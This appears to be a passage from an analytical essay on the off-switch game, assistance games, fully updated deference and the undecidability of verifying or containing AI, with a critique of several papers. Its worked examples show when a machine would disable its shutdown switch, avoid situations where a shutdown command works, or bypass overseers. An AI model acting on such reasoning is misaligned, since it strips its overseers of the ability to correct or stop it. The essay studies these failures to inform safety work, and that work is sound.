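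Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person blocks the action when it is bad. Deferring helps because the person's choice depends on the action's value. If lightning switched the machine off 20% of the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth only 0.8 × 6 = 4.8.

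Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability q. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.2 × q × 10 = 8 − 10q.

This falls below 6 when q is above 20%, and the machine stops deferring. The limit depends on how sure the machine already is:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Error rate above which the machine stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
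| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10q | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10q | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10q | 1% |

When the stakes are equal, the machine defers only if the person is wrong less often than its own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the logistic choice rule instead of a fixed error rate, so people in their model make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is similar. They accept that a machine should not always defer. For instance, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

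Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine that ignores good evidence about what people want will often propose the wrong action. In simulations, the machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and forcing it to defer reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

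*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the machine's uncertainty as a move by Nature, which draws the action's value from a probability distribution. A machine whose beliefs match this distribution never does worse by deferring. A machine that wrongly assigns zero probability to the action being bad expects to gain nothing by deferring and will treat any attempt to stop it as a mistake.

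*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage a single programming error can do. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value and recommends an action to the machine. In 10% of machines, a wrong sign in the reward function makes the −50 look like +54, so these machines take the risky action whatever the person recommends. The −50 outcome therefore happens in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other outcomes are worth at most 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

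Adding a shutdown command does not help, because a machine with the error calculates a higher expected value for continuing. Carey then considers hard-wiring the machine to obey the command. The person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the machine starts on the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. But a machine with the error will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can, because it predicts that people will occasionally order a shutdown by mistake.

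Checking the machine's predictions of human behaviour may not reveal the error either. In another of Carey's examples, the machine treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly during a trial period, then takes the bad action every time.

The size of the loss depends on Carey's numbers. If 1% of machines had the wrong sign instead of 10%, the original game would be worth about +1.2 on average. More generally, the machine must have sensible uncertainty about everything that could matter, but it can't feasibly reason exactly about all possible goals and worlds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The machine would have to have a small incentive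 to keep the module and no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, so the objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

### Fully updated deference

Even a machine that starts out suitably uncertain about what people want may lose that uncertainty as it learns. The table for the off-switch game shows that the more confident the machine becomes, the less human error is enough to stop it deferring. Once it has learned all it can about what people want, it has no reason to defer to anyone who might be mistaken. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

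The machine may also disable the switch while it is still learning. Suppose an action is worth 10 if good and −10 if bad, the machine is 80% sure it is good, and people err 10% of the time. Deferring is then worth 7. If the machine can disable the switch and learn the answer by other means, and doing so lowers its payoff by 0.5, it expects 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 and prefers this to deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their model excludes it because the person's decision is the machine's only source of information.

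*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of assistance games. Its example is an AI that is supposed to satisfy human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, which gives it a reason to listen to people about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips.

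Defenders of assistance games reply that a machine that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correction, and that stopping it would make things worse by people's own standards. This holds if the true goal is among those the machine considers and its model of human behaviour is right. If either condition fails, more data can make the machine confident in the wrong goal, as it would with a smoker whose addiction it mistakes for enjoyment. The problem of fully updated deference is therefore largely Carey's problem at a later stage. Uncertainty may still help for a time, because a machine that defers while it learns gives people a chance to notice that it is learning the wrong thing. How long that chance lasts depends on how fast the machine learns and how reliable it thinks people are.

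### Private information on both sides

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine with the right goal may bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In their example, an AI has code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

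| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best strategy is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so part of the benefit of asking comes from the AI not always doing it.

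Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI's best strategy is to ask about all code if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but to run one type of code without asking if the person sees the whole number.

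Enough communication solves the problem. In the first example, if the AI can report the type of code before asking, the person allows only the two good combinations. The average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI never has to bypass anyone. But a channel too narrow for everything the AI knows can reduce deference, sometimes from always to almost never. This case may be more realistic, because an AI that knows far more than its overseers could probably report only a small part of what it knows. These results also assume that both sides have the same goal. If developers are unsure of that, they may prefer an AI that always asks, though in the first example they would lose 0.75 on average.

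### An assistant trained in Minecraft

Early assistance games usually had around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and only the person sees the plan. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point.

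They avoided having to agree on a strategy by first modeling how people play and then training the assistant to respond to that model. The model combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly, while models that only imitated people built too slowly.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, produced assistants that did almost nothing, probably because early guesses about the house were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. One part of its network predicts the house and another the person's next action, and a search algorithm like the one in the Go program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with a model trained only to predict human building and with a version of that model fine-tuned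 to imitate an expert human assistant. In 1,000 simulated games per assistant, the averages were:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human building | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

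Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned model and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections, so when it had built walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals, and the assistant's response to corrections is a modest form of the deference that the theory predicts. However, the experiment had no off switch and gave the assistant no way to gain by resisting correction. It also did not compare the assistant with one trained by full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in this game.

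Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a written task description, the assistant would talk to this user without seeing the description, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would go by the description rather than the user's satisfaction. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs that the user had missed. In both versions, the developers have to write down the goal for training, and the assistant learns to serve real users only to the extent that the written goals and simulated users resemble real ones.

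## The halting problem and the limits of checking an AI

Developers would like to check that an AI will do no harm before they release it, however they trained it. No program can do this perfectly for every possible AI. The proof shows that a perfect check for harm would also solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. Most of the earlier reductions were attempts to borrow another field's methods, while this one uses the known difficulty of one problem to show that another is at least as hard.

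### From halting to harm

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then H could be used to write another program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D reads its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

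It can be very hard to tell whether even a short program will ever stop. For example, a program could try every combination of positive whole numbers a, b and c and whole numbers n above 2, and stop if it finds one where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that no such combination exists, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove him right, which means the program never stops. A perfect test for halting would have settled the question without any new mathematics.

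Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, reduce the halting problem to the problem of deciding whether a program will cause harm. For any program P, one can build an agent that first runs P in isolation, so that P itself can't cause harm, and then does something harmful, such as deleting its user's files. The agent does harm exactly when P halts, so a perfect test for harm would also decide whether P halts. For example, if P searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halts when it finds one, the agent is harmless only because the theorem is true.

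Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, extends this to almost anything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. No program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written.

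Alfonseca and colleagues omit the word "semantic" when they state the theorem, which makes their version false. Whether a program's text contains a delete command is a non-trivial property, but a text search can check it. Such checks can be useful. If a programming language has no other way to delete files, a program that passes will never delete one. But the check also rejects some harmless programs, including the agent that searches for a solution to Fermat's equation.

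Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Keeping the machine switched off doesn't count, because that also blocks harmless actions. They assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program and can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no program can solve the containment problem.

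The assumption doesn't quite support the conclusion, because a machine that can run any program may still be predictable in some ways. Suppose a computer runs whatever program it receives but discards every command to delete a file. It can still simulate any program, so nobody can predict in general when it will stop, but it is easy to prove that it never deletes a file.

### What developers can still do

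Developers can try to prove something about the particular program they want to release, as mathematicians in effect did for the Fermat search. They don't need a test that is right about every program.

A checker can reject every program that it can't prove harmless. For example, it could search for a proof for a week and approve the program only if it finds one. Such a checker never approves a harmful program, as long as its definition of harm is right. Rice's theorem implies that it must also reject some harmless programs. The theorem doesn't show whether those include the AI systems people would want to use.

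Another option is to accept some errors. In the first version of their paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca and colleagues argued that containment is impossible. By 2021 they claimed only that "total" containment is impossible, and added that in the best case people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But a low error rate can still leave a high risk. Suppose only 1% of the agents that a training method produces are harmless, and a test passes every harmless agent and one in a thousand harmful ones. If developers keep training new agents until one passes, there is a 9% chance that that agent is harmful.

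Real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem decidable in principle. If a computer without outside input returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so a tester only has to run it until it stops or repeats a state. But 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, allow about 10⁹⁰ states. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, going through them all would take more than 10⁷² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

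A proof can avoid this by covering all the states at once. If a counter starts at 0 and only ever goes up by 2, we know it will always be even without checking each value.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that limiting a system to finite memory does not make its alignment verifiable. Checking a single finite system can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide which properties hold in all finite systems. Both results are correct, but the first concerns the worst case and the second covers all finite systems, while developers release particular systems on particular hardware. A weak verifier can also use an interactive proof with a powerful prover it doesn't trust to check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, if somebody can state the problem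 formally.

The same paper extends the argument to AI systems that rewrite themselves. No program can decide, for every system, whether its next version will still be safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting guarantee is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow. For example, a system might be able to rewrite how it chooses its actions, but not an outer layer that discards every delete command. Its behaviour could keep changing forever, and it would still never delete a file. More generally, a system could require proof that a new version of itself meets the same condition before installing it.

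### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems. They propose building AI from parts with proven properties and combining the parts only in ways that preserve those properties. Above all, they want systems that always halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts because it performs a fixed amount of computation on every input.

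Developers can filter the network's outputs with a judge function, which takes each input and output and returns "true" or "false". If it returns "false", the system replaces the output with a default that the judge accepts, such as a refusal. Every final output therefore satisfies the judge, whatever the network computes.

Agents make this guarantee harder to keep. A language model writes until it produces a token that marks the end, which it might never do, so developers limit the length of its answers. An agent calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop, which needs its own limit. The judge also has to consider the whole run, because if it checks each bank transfer separately and approves any below $1,000, the agent can empty an account with a hundred small transfers.

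Melo and colleagues suggest stopping the outer loop with a counter, or with a utility function whose time penalty grows until stopping is always better. A counter guarantees that the agent stops, provided the agent can't change it. The penalty only gives the agent a reason to stop, and it works only if training has given the agent that utility function.

Other properties of an agent can still be undecidable even if it always halts. Suppose an agent receives a number n, looks for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem among numbers up to n, and deletes files if it finds one. It halts for every n, but it is harmless for every n only because the theorem is true. If the agent instead runs the first n steps of an arbitrary program and deletes files if that program halts, checking that the agent is harmless for every n requires solving the halting problem. Developers therefore need to limit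 the size of the input as well.

With inputs of L bits, there are 2ᴸ cases to check. Melo and colleagues want limits that people can handle in practice, and they contrast 2⁸⁰ states with the 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ that one megabit of memory allows. Checking 2⁸⁰ states at 10¹⁸ a second would take two weeks. But a prompt of 100 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions, so checking every case is infeasible for a language model, and most of the protection would have to come from the filter.

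The filter's reliability depends on the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. They also acknowledge that a system that always halts can still be misaligned. For example, a program could delete every file and then stop. Harm depends partly on what happens after the output leaves the system. The same chemical instructions may help a teacher or a poisoner, and a judge that sees only the text can't distinguish the two uses. If developers train a classifier to act as the judge, they can prove that it approved every output, but not that every output was harmless.

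### What computer-checked proofs change

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets an exact specification. Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed it as a way of containing a superintelligence because it worked only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. Verification has been limited to such programs partly because the proofs require a lot of expert work.

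AI systems can now write difficult proofs in a form that a computer can check. For example, OpenAI's 2026 proof of the unique games conjecture came with a certificate for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. A checker applies fixed rules to each step, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Even a deceptive AI couldn't get a false theorem past a correct checker.

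Turing's theorem still holds for these systems, so they can't determine for every program whether it halts. But developers can attempt far more proofs about particular programs than before, so if they reject every program they can't prove harmless, they should lose fewer useful ones.

People still have to check that the theorem is the one they need. Suppose an AI proves that an agent never uses the delete command. Even if the proof is flawless, the agent could overwrite the files with blanks or persuade the user to delete them. A better prover would not fix this, because the mistake is in the specification.

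A good specification is easy to write for some software, such as a sorting program, which should return the same items in order. Nobody has a comparable definition of "does no harm" for a chatbot. Even when a property of a large neural network has an exact definition, a proof that the network has it may be too long to find, since training doesn't produce an explanation of why the network behaves as it does.

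The software around an AI is a more promising target for verification. Developers could try to verify the counter that ends an agent's run, the layer that discards forbidden commands, or the small shutdown module that Carey proposed for assistance games. These programs can be short, and it is fairly clear what they should do.

### Alignment as reaching agreement

If people can't write down what they want, they have to convey it in other ways, such as ratings, examples and answers to questions. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026, first appeared in 2025) studies how much communication this takes.

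The model has M tasks and N agents, some of them people and some AI systems. Each task has D possible states and a function that gives every state a score from 0 to 1, such as how acceptable an answer is. The agents have different information and may start with different beliefs. They exchange messages and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They have reached agreement when, for each task and each pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

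Let ν measure how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are, with 0 meaning that they share the same ones. The main results for agents with unlimited computing power, leaving out constant factors, are:

| | Communication in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Any method | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits |
| Methods that first establish shared beliefs in a certain way, with each bit having a limited effect on beliefs | At least MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
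| Nayebi's own method | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

Doubling the number of tasks doubles the first bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a small number of objectives.

The first bound alone supports this only weakly. With 1,000 tasks, 100 agents and an ε of 0.01, it comes to about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, which is very little data by the standards of AI training. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of tasks is enormous, for instance if every possible situation needs its own objective.

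The dependence on D is more worrying, because a task with 300 independent yes-or-no features has about 10⁹⁰ states. Agents with limited computing power face a similar problem if they learn about each other's beliefs only from random samples. If two agents disagree only about a situation that comes up once in a million samples, they need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large state space, and recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where safety matters most.

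This lower bound assumes that the agents can learn only by sampling. People can also agree on a general rule, such as "never delete the backups", without going through the situations it covers, much as a proof can cover many states at once. The rule may have exceptions nobody thought of, so the problem remains, but agreement can take much less work.

Nayebi also calculates that for two agents with limited computing power, shared initial beliefs and very loose standards of agreement, the number of steps needed to agree would far exceed the number of atoms in the universe. That figure is an upper bound for one method. It shows that the method guarantees little, but a better method might need far fewer steps.

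The paper presents debate and assistance games as special cases of reaching agreement. A hard problem can have easy special cases, so this doesn't show that either of them is hard. To apply the hardness results to them, somebody would have to show that the worst cases in the proofs also occur when people try to align an AI. The definition may also demand more than alignment requires, because it requires people to agree with one another about every task, and a voting rule can choose a policy for people who still disagree.

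Nayebi's five ranked utilities for corrigibility are meant to keep M small with objectives most people could accept. But D can still be huge, and the largest error in the learned utilities may occur in a situation too rare to appear in the training data.
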